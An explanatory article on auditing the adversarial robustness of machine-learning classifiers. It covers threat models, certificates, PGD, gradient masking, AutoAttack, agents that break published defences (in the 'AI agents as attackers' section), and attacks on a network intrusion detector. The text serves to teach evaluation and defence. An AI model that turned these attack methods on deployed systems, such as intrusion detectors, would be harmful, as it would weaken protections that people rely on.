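# Adversarial Robustness Audits of Machine-Learning Models: What Attacks and Certificates Can Establish

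## Robustness claims and the evidence for them

An adversarial robustness audit is a structured assessment of whether the evidence supports a claim that a machine-learning model still answers correctly when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Most of the models examined this way are classifiers, which take an input (such as an image, a record of network traffic or a card payment) as a list of numbers, compute a score for each possible class, and output the class with the highest score. Developers normally report a classifier's clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on test examples kept out of training, but this is a poor guide to how it behaves under deliberate interference. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that even where a model outperforms people on ordinary inputs, an adversary can often reduce its accuracy to that of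 random guessing.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that the model gets it wrong. Without limits, an attacker could swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog, which would expose no fault in the classifier. Most research sets the limits by distance. The ℓ∞ distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any single number, and the ℓ2 distance is the straight-line length of the whole change. If the colour values of an image run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight brightness steps at once. An ℓ2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread over all of them. The same number therefore permits very different changes under the two distances. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, and shifting each of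 them by 8/255, or about 0.03, produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74.

### The threat model

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows, wants and may change. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model predicts any wrong class, from targeted attacks, which must make it predict a class the attacker has chosen. In some applications, only one kind of error helps the attacker. A malware writer, for example, wants a detector to label a malicious program harmless, and gains nothing if it labels a harmless program malicious.

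Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and understands any defence around it. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and observe outputs, sometimes with a limited number of queries or without seeing the scores. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds grey-box access for the cases in between and no-box for an attacker with neither knowledge nor direct access. Evaluators usually grant white-box access even where real attackers would have less, because it permits the strongest attacks. Another reason is that a defence that holds against a fully informed attacker also holds against one who knows less, while a defence that depends on secrecy may fail once the secret is out.

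The perturbation set contains every altered version of an input that the threat model allows, often every point within a distance ε of the original. Carlini and colleagues concede that such distance limits match real threats poorly. A malware author, for example, may rewrite most of a file as long as the malware still works. They still defend the limits as a useful exercise because a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. But a good result within a small distance is only weak evidence that the model will withstand an attacker who ignores that limit.

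A robustness claim without a threat model is either impossible to refute or trivially false. Results from one threat model also lose their meaning when applied to another. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning in robots and other physical systems, warns against comparing attack success rates across different attackers or goals, because the rates measure different risks.

### What a complete claim contains

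Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, define a robustness claim as an explicit assertion that an identified system, model or component will maintain stated behaviour under specified conditions and according to stated acceptance criteria. For a classifier, this means that the claim has to name the model, the inputs, the perturbation set and the acceptance criterion. A complete claim about an image classifier might read: "With this fixed set of weights, the network correctly classifies at least 60% of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, whatever change anyone makes to them of at most 2/255 per colour value." (CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.)

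Leaving out any part makes the claim impossible to assess. If the developer retrains the network, the old results describe a model that is no longer in use. If the claim omits the inputs, readers can't tell whether it covers the test images, all photographs or only the easy ones. The perturbation set matters too, because a network that can fairly be called robust at a small perturbation limit may not merit that description at a larger one. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) could prove a small network for reading handwritten digits robust for 88% of the inputs at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, 68% at 0.2 and 36% at 0.25.

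The acceptance criterion determines whether a measurement passes or fails. It should normally include a minimum clean accuracy, because a classifier that always outputs the same class is perfectly stable but useless. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports text classifiers that came close to this after training for provable robustness. Their provable accuracy stayed near their clean accuracy, but their clean accuracy was only about 52%.

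### A claim that can be checked by hand

For a linear classifier, we can calculate the exact size of the smallest input change that causes an error. For example, a classifier that takes two numbers might compute the score f(x) = w·x + b, where w = (3, −4) and b = −1.2, and output class A when the score is positive and class B otherwise. At x = (1, 0.2), the score is 3 × 1 − 4 × 0.2 − 1.2 = 1, so the output is A, which we take to be correct.

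Now an attacker adds a change δ = (δ₁, δ₂). The new score is 1 + 3δ₁ − 4δ₂, and the attacker wants to bring it down to zero.

An ℓ∞ limit of ε allows each number to change by at most ε. Lowering the first number by ε and raising the second by ε reduces the score by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε, which is the largest possible reduction because each term is at its maximum. The score reaches zero when 7ε = 1, so the exact radius is 1/7, or about 0.143. Every smaller change leaves the answer at A, and a change of exactly that size can flip it.

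Under an ℓ2 limit of ε, the most damaging change points in the opposite direction to w. It lowers the score by ε times the length of w, which is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the exact radius is 1/5. The change (−0.12, 0.16) has length 0.2 and moves the input to (0.88, 0.36), where the score is 2.64 − 1.44 − 1.2 = 0.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, prove the general rule that the distance from x to the boundary between the classes is |f(x)| divided by a norm of w. For ℓ∞ distance, that norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, here 7. For ℓ2 distance, it is the ordinary length of w, here 5.

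The example also shows why a claim has to state which distance it uses. For the same model and input, the claim that x keeps its class at a limit of 0.15 is true in ℓ2, because 0.15 is less than 1/5, but false in ℓ∞, because 0.15 is more than 1/7.

A deep network has no such formula. It alternates linear steps with non-linear ones, commonly the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. As long as the same internal units stay above zero, the network behaves like a linear classifier with a particular w. A change to the input can switch units on or off, which changes w. A network with m such units has up to 2^m on-off patterns, and the nearest failure may lie in any pattern that occurs within the perturbation set. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes the search for the smallest harmful change as non-convex and NP-hard,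 which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. It also describes the computation as prohibitive for large networks with ordinary training. Auditors therefore have to rely on evidence that falls short of the exact radius.

### Attacks, certificates and samples

That evidence comes in three kinds, and the linear classifier can illustrate all of them. The example is again the false claim that x stays in class A under every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.15.

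An attack is a search for a counterexample, an allowed input that violates the claim. Here the change (−0.15, 0.15) gives a score of −0.05 and the output B. One such input is enough to refute the claim, and anyone can confirm that it does by running the model once.

A certificate is a proof that no allowed change alters the prediction at one input. Some methods instead give a statistical guarantee with a stated error rate. No certificate can exist at a perturbation size of 0.15, but one exists at 0.14 because the score can fall by at most 7 × 0.14 = 0.98, which leaves it at 0.02 or higher everywhere in the perturbation set.

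Testing a random sample of changes estimates how often failures occur under random noise, but it can miss a failure that an attacker would find at once. Suppose the allowed changes form a square, and the harmful ones fill a small triangle in one corner, about 1/860 of the area. An auditor who tries 300 changes drawn at random from the square will see no failure about 71% of the time.

The gap between random noise and worst-case changes widens as the number of input values grows. Franceschi and colleagues show that, for a linear classifier with typical weights and d input values, random noise must be larger than the worst-case change by a factor on the order of √d to do comparable damage. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, √d is about 55. Their experiments on deep image classifiers fit the same pattern. Carlini and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a million random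 trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

Attacks can overestimate a model's robustness because they miss failures, while certificates can underestimate it. Goodfellow and Papernot, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, observe that a tester who finds n failures knows that there are at least n, while security requires confidence that there are at most n. Certificates can provide that kind of assurance, but Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, note that the guarantees from checking individual inputs hold only for small regions around those inputs. Certifying every image in a test set therefore does not prove that the model is robust on a new photograph that a user uploads.

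### The order of the three accuracies

Auditors usually report the results of attacks and certificates as percentages of a test set. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a verifier, the software that searches for proofs, has produced a certificate. True robust accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly at every point of the perturbation set. Accuracy under attack is the share that the model still classifies correctly when a particular attack is run on each input. For the same test set and perturbation set, certified accuracy is never higher than true robust accuracy, which is never higher than accuracy under attack. An input that the model misclassifies before any perturbation counts against all three.

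Take any input that counts towards certified accuracy. The model classifies it correctly and no allowed change alters the prediction, so the model is correct throughout the perturbation set, and the input also counts towards true robust accuracy. Next take any input that counts towards true robust accuracy. No allowed change produces an error, so no attack that respects the limits can find one, and the input also counts towards accuracy under attack. Each group lies inside the next. Dividing by the number of test inputs gives

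certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The argument holds only if both sides of the inequality use the same model, inputs and perturbation set, and the verifier never certifies a false property. If a certificate holds only with a stated error rate, so does the inequality. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares ℓ2-certified accuracy with the results of ℓ∞ attacks at the same numerical radius, and rightly describes the comparison as a consistency check. As the linear example showed, a model with a guarantee at 0.15 in ℓ2 can still be successfully attacked at 0.15 in ℓ∞.

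Robustness figures can also be hard to compare because they use different denominators. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 inputs correctly, and an attack then makes it misclassify 20 of those 80. Accuracy under attack is 60%. The attack success rate is 25% if it counts only the inputs that were correct before the attack, and 20% if it counts all of them. Subtracting either rate from 100% therefore overstates accuracy under attack, giving 75% or 80%.

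The gap between the two outer numbers determines how informative they are. Maleki and Adibi tested each of two digit networks with two verifiers and PGD, a widely used attack. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a "student" network on CIFAR-10 to imitate a more accurate "teacher" while keeping the student easy to verify. They attacked both networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. The text classifier in the last row is a Mamba-type model with no robustness training, attacked by synonym substitution.

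| Source | Model and perturbation set | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maleki and Adibi | First digit network, ℓ∞ 0.1 | 42% (fast verifier), 88% (slow verifier) | 90% |
| Maleki and Adibi | Second digit network, ℓ∞ 0.1 | 82% (fast verifier), 88% (slow verifier) | 88% |
| Melis and colleagues | Student network, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 65.08% | 68.39% |
| Melis and colleagues | Teacher network, ℓ∞ 2/255 | about 0% | 72.41% |
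| *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* | Text classifier, synonym substitution | 0% | about 50% |

For the second digit network, the bounds agree to the precision given, so the true robust accuracy is 88%. For the first, it lies between 88% and 90%, but an auditor with only the fast verifier would have known only that it was between 42% and 90%. The lower bound of 42% was low because the method of proof was loose, not because the network was weak. Tighter proofs take a lot of computing time, though, and the slow verifier averaged about five and a half hours per image.

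The student and the teacher are harder to compare. The teacher has higher accuracy under attack, but the student has much higher certified accuracy, which is a guaranteed minimum. The student's true robust accuracy lies within a band of about three percentage points, while the teacher's could be almost anything up to 72.41%. These figures therefore don't show which network resists more changes.

When an attack fails on an input, either the perturbation set around that input contains no adversarial example or the search missed one. A search can miss one, for example, because it runs too few steps, uses bad settings, or faces a defence that hides the signals that guide the attack. Carlini and colleagues report that other researchers quickly overturned most published defences. They therefore call for adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs with knowledge of the particular defence. They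 also recommend scoring several attacks input by input, so that an input counts as a failure if any of them succeeds. If two attacks each break a different 30% of the inputs, this method gives a score of 40%, whereas scoring each attack separately gives 70% for both.

Certificates combine the same way, because one valid proof is enough to certify an input. In another experiment by Maleki and Adibi, a slow verifier certified 22% of the inputs alone and 36% together with a faster one. Adding attacks can only lower the upper bound on the share of robust inputs, and adding verifiers can only raise the lower bound.

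### What a run without failures proves

The ordering applies only to the tested inputs. Extending it to new inputs requires statistics, and the simplest case is a test with no failures.

Suppose each independent trial fails with probability p. The chance that n trials in a row succeed is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean run of that length would be a surprise. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have a probability of only 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives

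p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 10 the bound is about 26%, and for n = 300 it is about 1%. A useful approximation is 3/n. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the number of clean trials that bring the bound below a given rate: 29 for 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many trials, so only very large tests provide strong evidence against rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a language model that gives harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would pass a suite of 313 prompts without a failure 73.1% of the time.

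The teacher network in the table is one case that needs the bound. Its certified accuracy of "about 0%" rests on ten images, none of which the verifier certified within 1,000 seconds. If those ten are as good as a random draw, the 95% upper bound on the share of images the verifier could certify in that time is 26%. This bound applies only to what the verifier can certify, since images without a certificate may still be robust.

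*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) sets out the formula's assumptions. The tester must fix the number of trials in advance, because stopping when the results look good invalidates the bound. The trials must also be independent, which they are not if, for example, many test documents share an author. Over many repeated audits, the procedure sets the bound too low at most 5% of the time, but the bound does not give the probability that the model is safe.

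The trials must also come from the conditions in which the model will operate, but an attacker can change those conditions at will. In the linear example, the true failure rate under random noise is 0.12%, so 300 random changes without a failure would correctly bound it at 1%, but an attacker who picks the corner of the square succeeds every time.

The meaning of the bound therefore depends on what counts as a trial. If an auditor draws 300 inputs at random and an attack fails on all of them, then with 95% confidence that attack would succeed on at most about 1% of inputs from the same source, though a stronger attack could succeed on more. If a verifier certifies all 300 and the model classifies them correctly, then with the same confidence at most about 1% of inputs from that source would be uncertified or misclassified, and this limit holds for every attack within the perturbation set.

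### The audit as a judgement

Attacks, verifiers and samples produce evidence, which an auditor then judges. According to Owotogbe and colleagues, a test yields observations under particular conditions, while an audit assesses whether the evidence is adequate for the claim, within a defined scope and against stated criteria, and reports the limits of that assessment. Laws such as the EU AI Act require an appropriate level of robustness from high-risk systems but do not by themselves specify how to carry out such an audit.

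For example, the evidence supports a claim that the student network's robust accuracy on the tested images is at least 60% at 2/255, because its certified accuracy is 65.08%. The evidence refutes a claim of at least 70%, because the network's accuracy under attack was only 68.39%. It does not settle a claim of at least 67%, which falls between these two bounds. For the teacher network, the evidence does not settle even the 60% claim, although that network's accuracy under attack is higher.

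An auditor's access to the model limits which of these findings the auditor can establish. With black-box access, the auditor can run query-based attacks and draw samples, but most methods of proof need the parameters. Owotogbe and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, training data, documentation and internal test results. The auditor's access is separate from the attacker's access in the threat model. An auditor may need the full parameters to assess a claim about attackers who will never see them. If an auditor with only black-box access fails to break the model, that failure is not evidence about attackers who know more.

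## Image-classifier defences that failed under stronger attacks

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial images that have proved ineffective. Usually, the developers had attacked their own defence, seen the attack fail on many images, and reported high accuracy. Researchers later found adversarial examples that the attack had missed. These failures matter to auditors because the early evaluations looked credible, and many contained errors that an outsider can check for.

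### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the most popular white-box attack on image classifiers. It needs a loss, which is a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. The gradient of the loss lists, for each input number, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Under an ℓ∞ limit, one step of the attack is

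new x = Proj(x + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x)).

The attack starts at the original image or at a random point within the allowed distance ε. It computes the gradient there and keeps only the sign of each entry, so every colour value moves by the full step size α in whichever direction raises the loss. This suits the ℓ∞ distance, which depends only on the largest change to any value. The projection (Proj) then takes any value that is more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid colour range, and moves it back to the nearest allowed value. The attack repeats this for tens to thousands of steps. It may then restart from other random points, and an image counts as broken if any run ends in a misclassification.

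The linear classifier from the previous section illustrates the procedure. Its score at (1, 0.2) is 1, and the attacker wants a negative score within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.15. If the loss is minus the score, its gradient is (−3, 4) and the signs are (−1, 1). With a step size of 0.1, the first step leads to (0.9, 0.3), where the score is 0.3. The second leads to (0.8, 0.4), which is outside the limit, so the projection moves it back to (0.85, 0.35). The attack succeeds because the score there is −0.05.

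In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, so the attack has to recompute it at every step. The attack can still get stuck at a point where no small move raises the loss, which is why evaluators use restarts. Small coding errors can also weaken an attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined one evaluation whose version of PGD used the raw gradient instead of its sign. When a classifier is confident, the entries of the gradient can shrink to 0.00001 or less, so without the sign the attack hardly moves. It succeeded on 8.5% of attempts, while the same code with a loss less prone to this problem succeeded on more than 32%.

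PGD also assumes that each input value can change independently, which is reasonable for pixels but not for records such as network traffic, whose fields depend on one another.

### How a defence can hide its gradient

Suppose a developer tries to defend the linear classifier by rounding each input number to two decimal places before computing the score. The rounding function is flat except where it jumps, so the gradient of the loss is (0, 0) at almost every point. With no gradient to follow, PGD stays at its starting point, and the evaluator records that the input withstood the attack.

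But the defence has not made the classifier more robust. Rounding leaves the input (0.85, 0.35) unchanged, so its score is still −0.05 and the classifier still gets it wrong. This is gradient masking, in which the model lacks gradients that are useful to an attacker but still has the same adversarial examples.

An attacker can get around the rounding in at least two ways. The first is to measure the slope over a longer distance. Changing the first number from 0.95 to 1.05 raises the score from 0.85 to 1.15, a slope of 3. The second is to run the classifier with its rounding but compute the gradient as if rounding left its input unchanged. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced a general form of this second method, called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. It replaces any step that has no useful slope with a smooth function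 that behaves similarly, but only when computing the gradient.

### Nine defences in 2018, thirteen in 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose papers claimed robustness against white-box attackers without proving it. Seven relied on hidden gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the limits set in the original papers.

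Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, works much like the rounding example. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 (about 8/255), and an attack using the smooth approximation reduced this to 0%.

Other defences used randomness to obscure the gradient. One resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random choice was of little use for the next. Its developers dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random choices at each step, and accuracy on the images that the model had originally classified correctly fell from 32.8% to 0%.

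Two of the nine methods did not hide their gradients, and the stronger attacks did not refute their claims. Both used adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to classify the resulting images correctly. The better of the two kept 47% accuracy under perturbations of up to 0.031.

By 2020, developers tested nearly all new defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defences from leading conferences to illustrate different strategies, and circumvented all of them with existing techniques. They blame the original evaluations' method, in particular the habit of reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defence without redesigning it for the new one.

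The table gives a selection of results from both investigations. All are for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ limits.

| Source | Defence | Limit | Accuracy in the earlier evaluation | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | Thermometer encoding | 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Athalye and colleagues | Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Athalye and colleagues | Redrawing the image before classifying it | 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
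| Tramèr and colleagues | Keeping only the largest values in each layer, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Ensemble trained for diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Mixing the input with other images | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Adversarially trained detectors, one per class | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

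Defeating the ensemble took little more than running attacks for longer and repeating them. Its developers had run PGD for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 50 steps cut it to 20%. At 250 steps it reached 10%, and further steps made no difference. Three repetitions per image lowered it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image that the model already misclassifies and works back towards the original, lowered it to 5%, and repeating that attack lowered it to 0%.

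The defence that keeps only the largest values in each layer took more thought to attack. A tiny change in the input alters which values survive, so the loss jumps and the gradient at a single point is misleading. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near each image.

Some defences kept some accuracy under the stronger attacks. The mixing defence scored close to the 42.5% that its underlying model reached alone, so the mixing added almost nothing. In several cases, a new defence made adversarial training less effective. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training scored 30%, against 47% for adversarial training alone, probably because training used an attack too weak to find the model's real errors.

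### Signs of a weak evaluation

Both investigations looked for results that a properly working attack could not produce. An auditor can apply most of these checks to a published evaluation without designing a new attack.

- An attack with no limit on the change must bring accuracy to zero, because the attacker could simply replace the image with one from another class. The error-correcting defence still scored nearly 40% at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5. That limit lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey square, on which no classifier can be right for more than one of the ten classes.
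- A larger limit must make the attack more successful. Every change allowed at the smaller limit is also allowed at the larger one, and there are many more besides.
- More steps or restarts must not help much. If they do, the search had not finished, and the reported accuracy partly reflects how long the evaluator was willing to wait.
- A black-box attack must not beat a white-box attack, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Images made to fool a different model cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained thermometer model to 67%, while the developers' own white-box attack had left it at 80%.
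- A one-step attack must not beat a many-step attack. If it does, the longer search is probably getting stuck.
- Random sampling must not find adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. A search with directions should do better than one without.
- An attack designed for the defence should clearly beat one that ignores it. If the two score about the same, the design has probably missed whatever makes the defence work.

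An attack can pass all of these checks and still be weak, although failing one shows that something is wrong with it. Athalye and colleagues had listed five of these signs, and developers began to treat the five as a sufficient test for gradient masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the test is not sufficient because the signs do not cover every form of masking. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list might be incomplete.

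### AutoAttack and its limits

One remedy for developers' badly tuned attacks is an attack that needs no tuning. Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack for this purpose in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its loss.

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss so far has stopped increasing, it halves the step size and resumes from the point with the highest loss.

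The cross-entropy loss causes trouble because it depends on the scale of the classifier's scores. If three classes have scores of 5, 3 and 1, and the first is correct, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of about 87%, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged, but it makes the probabilities of the wrong classes so small that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds them to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model on which this happened for almost every colour value. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD effective again.

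Their alternative loss divides one difference between scores by another. For a correctly classified image it is

−(highest score − second-highest score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

In the example this is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and it stays at −0.5 when the scores grow a hundredfold. It becomes positive only when the model makes a mistake.

AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, each using a different loss. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, whereas Auto-PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed distance. Square Attack is a black-box method that makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it. AutoAttack combines different kinds of attack because similar ones tend to fail in the same cases. The developers of the diverse ensemble had tried several attacks similar to PGD, and all of them had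 missed the same errors.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It produced a lower accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points. They proposed it as a minimal test for new defences and said explicitly that it was not definitive.

There is good evidence that AutoAttack can miss weaknesses in a defence. Tramèr and colleagues evaluated four of the same defences, and their hand-designed attacks completely broke two that AutoAttack broke only partly. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to many defences that detect and reject suspicious inputs. Researchers have since built networks with counterexamples that AutoAttack does not find, which a later section on verifiers describes.

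RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, restricts which models may enter and invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, to discourage developers from building defences that resist little besides AutoAttack. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a third-party list, gives 71.1% as the top CIFAR-10 accuracy in 2026 at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, for a model from 2023. The list has only three entries, so the best published accuracy may well be higher.

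The newer figure is still an improvement on the 47% of 2018, and it comes from a stronger standard attack. The gain comes largely from adversarial training. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up against attack, but it scales poorly to large models, does not carry over between threat models, and reduces accuracy on clean inputs.

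### AI agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. That was reasonable for fixed tools such as AutoAttack, but an AI agent can read a defence's code and write an attack for it.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how well agents break defences. It contains 51 implementations of defences from real research code and 24 tidier ones from a self-study course. The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the usual limits. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on these images falls below half its clean accuracy.

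In the first results, from March 2025, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the real code. It got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, carried out a successful one-step attack on 13 and broke 11. The agent never found a fix when a defence masked its gradients in a way that sent the search in the wrong direction. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that the old version lacks.

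For the final version of the benchmark, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and their strongest ensemble of agents broke 37%. The ensemble broke 87% of the self-study versions, so much of the difficulty lies in messy code. Some of the defences already had published breaks that the models might have seen in training. But giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not help it much in the first round of tests, so memory probably explains little of its success.

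These figures are from mid-2025, and agents have improved greatly since, so 37% is best read as a lower bound. In newer work on language models, *Claudini* (2026), AI agents also devised white-box attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. Adaptive attacks have defeated many defences for language models, including all twelve examined in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025).

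Attacks run by AI agents change what counts as reasonable effort for auditors. In early 2025, an agent's attempt to break one defence cost about $0.50 to $4. A developer who reports only AutoAttack results today has skipped a cheap test that might have found more weaknesses.

### What a failed attack is worth

A successful attack shows that the model is not robust on the image attacked, but it does not necessarily refute the developer's claim. As Jung and Szyller (2026) point out in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, a reported accuracy under attack already allows for some failures, so one more adversarial example does not contradict it.

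The value of a failed attack depends on how likely it was to succeed if the defence were weak. Let w be the probability, before the test, that the defence is weak, and d the probability that the attack would expose a weak defence. If a strong defence always survives, then after a failed attack the probability that the defence is weak is

w(1 − d) / (w(1 − d) + 1 − w).

Suppose the probability w that a defence is weak is 7/9, or 78%, the share of the 2018 defences that relied on hidden gradients. If an attack that exposes one weak defence in five fails, that probability falls only to 74%. If an attack that exposes nine in ten fails, it falls to 26%. This calculation is too crude for a real audit because it treats every defence as either weak or strong, but it explains why a long list of failed attacks can be little evidence that a defence is strong. If the attacks are all alike, they fail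 on the same defences, so together they provide roughly as much evidence as one attack.

For 20 of the 51 real defences, the agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet never got the code into a form it could attack, so d was close to zero. Its failure to break those defences is no evidence that they are robust.

A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness the more likely it was to succeed against a weak defence. An auditor can run the same attack on an undefended copy of the model, where it should succeed, and can keep adding steps until accuracy stops falling. It also helps to use attacks that work on different principles and to give independent attackers the full code and weights. A failed attack is also more informative when the defence is simple, because the attack is less likely to have gone wrong in a way nobody noticed.

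Tramèr and colleagues reduced the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained detectors from 55% to 37% and believed that a much lower figure was unlikely. The defence was simple and showed no signs of masking, and doubling the steps to 200 and using ten restarts lowered the accuracy by only about one more percentage point. This is a good reason to think the true robust accuracy is not far below 37%, although only a certificate could guarantee it.

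An attack can also become less useful as a test over time. Tramèr and colleagues observe that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Once an attack becomes the standard test, developers can design around it, even unintentionally, by keeping whichever ideas score well. An attack designed after the developers have finalised the model avoids this problem, so its failure is stronger evidence of robustness than another good score on a familiar test.

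## An intrusion detector rated both robust and not robust

A network intrusion detector reads summaries of network traffic and labels each one as ordinary or as a type of attack. Its inputs are tabular data, rows of named fields such as byte count or protocol, and unlike pixels, these fields have to obey rules. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) attacked one such detector using AURORA, their open-source evaluation tool. The detector scored 13, 65, 73 or 83 out of 100, depending on which attacks they counted and how they combined the results.

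The traffic came from GeNIS, a dataset from the same research group. *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (Silva, Pinto and colleagues, 2025) explains that two attacking machines mapped a network, flooded its services and guessed passwords, while other recordings captured simulated office work and idle weekends. Each record summarises one flow, the packets that two machines exchange over a connection.

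The detector is a CatBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a record, such as whether the source sent more than 1,500 bytes. The model used only four fields: the number of bytes the source sent, the longest gap between its packets, the protocol, and the state of the connection. Its accuracy on ordinary test data was 99.74%. Silva and colleagues then attacked 1,000 randomly drawn test records, 99.3% of which the model had classified correctly.

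### Records that cannot exist

A model cannot compute with the word "TCP", so developers usually use one-hot encoding, which gives each protocol its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. With three protocols, TCP becomes (1, 0, 0) and UDP becomes (0, 1, 0). An attack designed for images treats the three columns as independent numbers, so it may return (0.7, 0.4, 0.1) for the protocol. It may also return 1,200.37 for the byte count. Neither value can occur in a real flow.

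The model may misclassify such a record, but no intruder could send traffic that produces it. The record therefore lies outside any realistic perturbation set, and an error on it does not disprove robustness to realistic perturbations. In the AURORA study, one unconstrained attack raised values in columns that can hold only 0 or 1 to as high as 247,739.

AURORA's constrained versions of these attacks repair each record after the attack. They round byte counts to whole numbers and, in each category, set the largest column to 1 and the others to 0. The repair can also undo the attack, since (0.7, 0.4, 0.1) turns back into TCP if that was the original protocol.

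A record can obey the format and still be unrealistic. Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça (2022), in *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns*, distinguish valid records, which obey the rules of the domain, from coherent ones, which also keep the characteristics of their class. A flooding attack that sends three packets may be valid traffic, but it is not coherent because three packets are too few to flood a target.

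### Four black-box attacks

A decision tree, like the rounding defence in the previous section, gives PGD no gradient to follow, because the tree's score changes only when a field crosses one of its thresholds. Silva and colleagues therefore left out the one gradient-based method in their tool. The other four methods need only the model's answers or scores.

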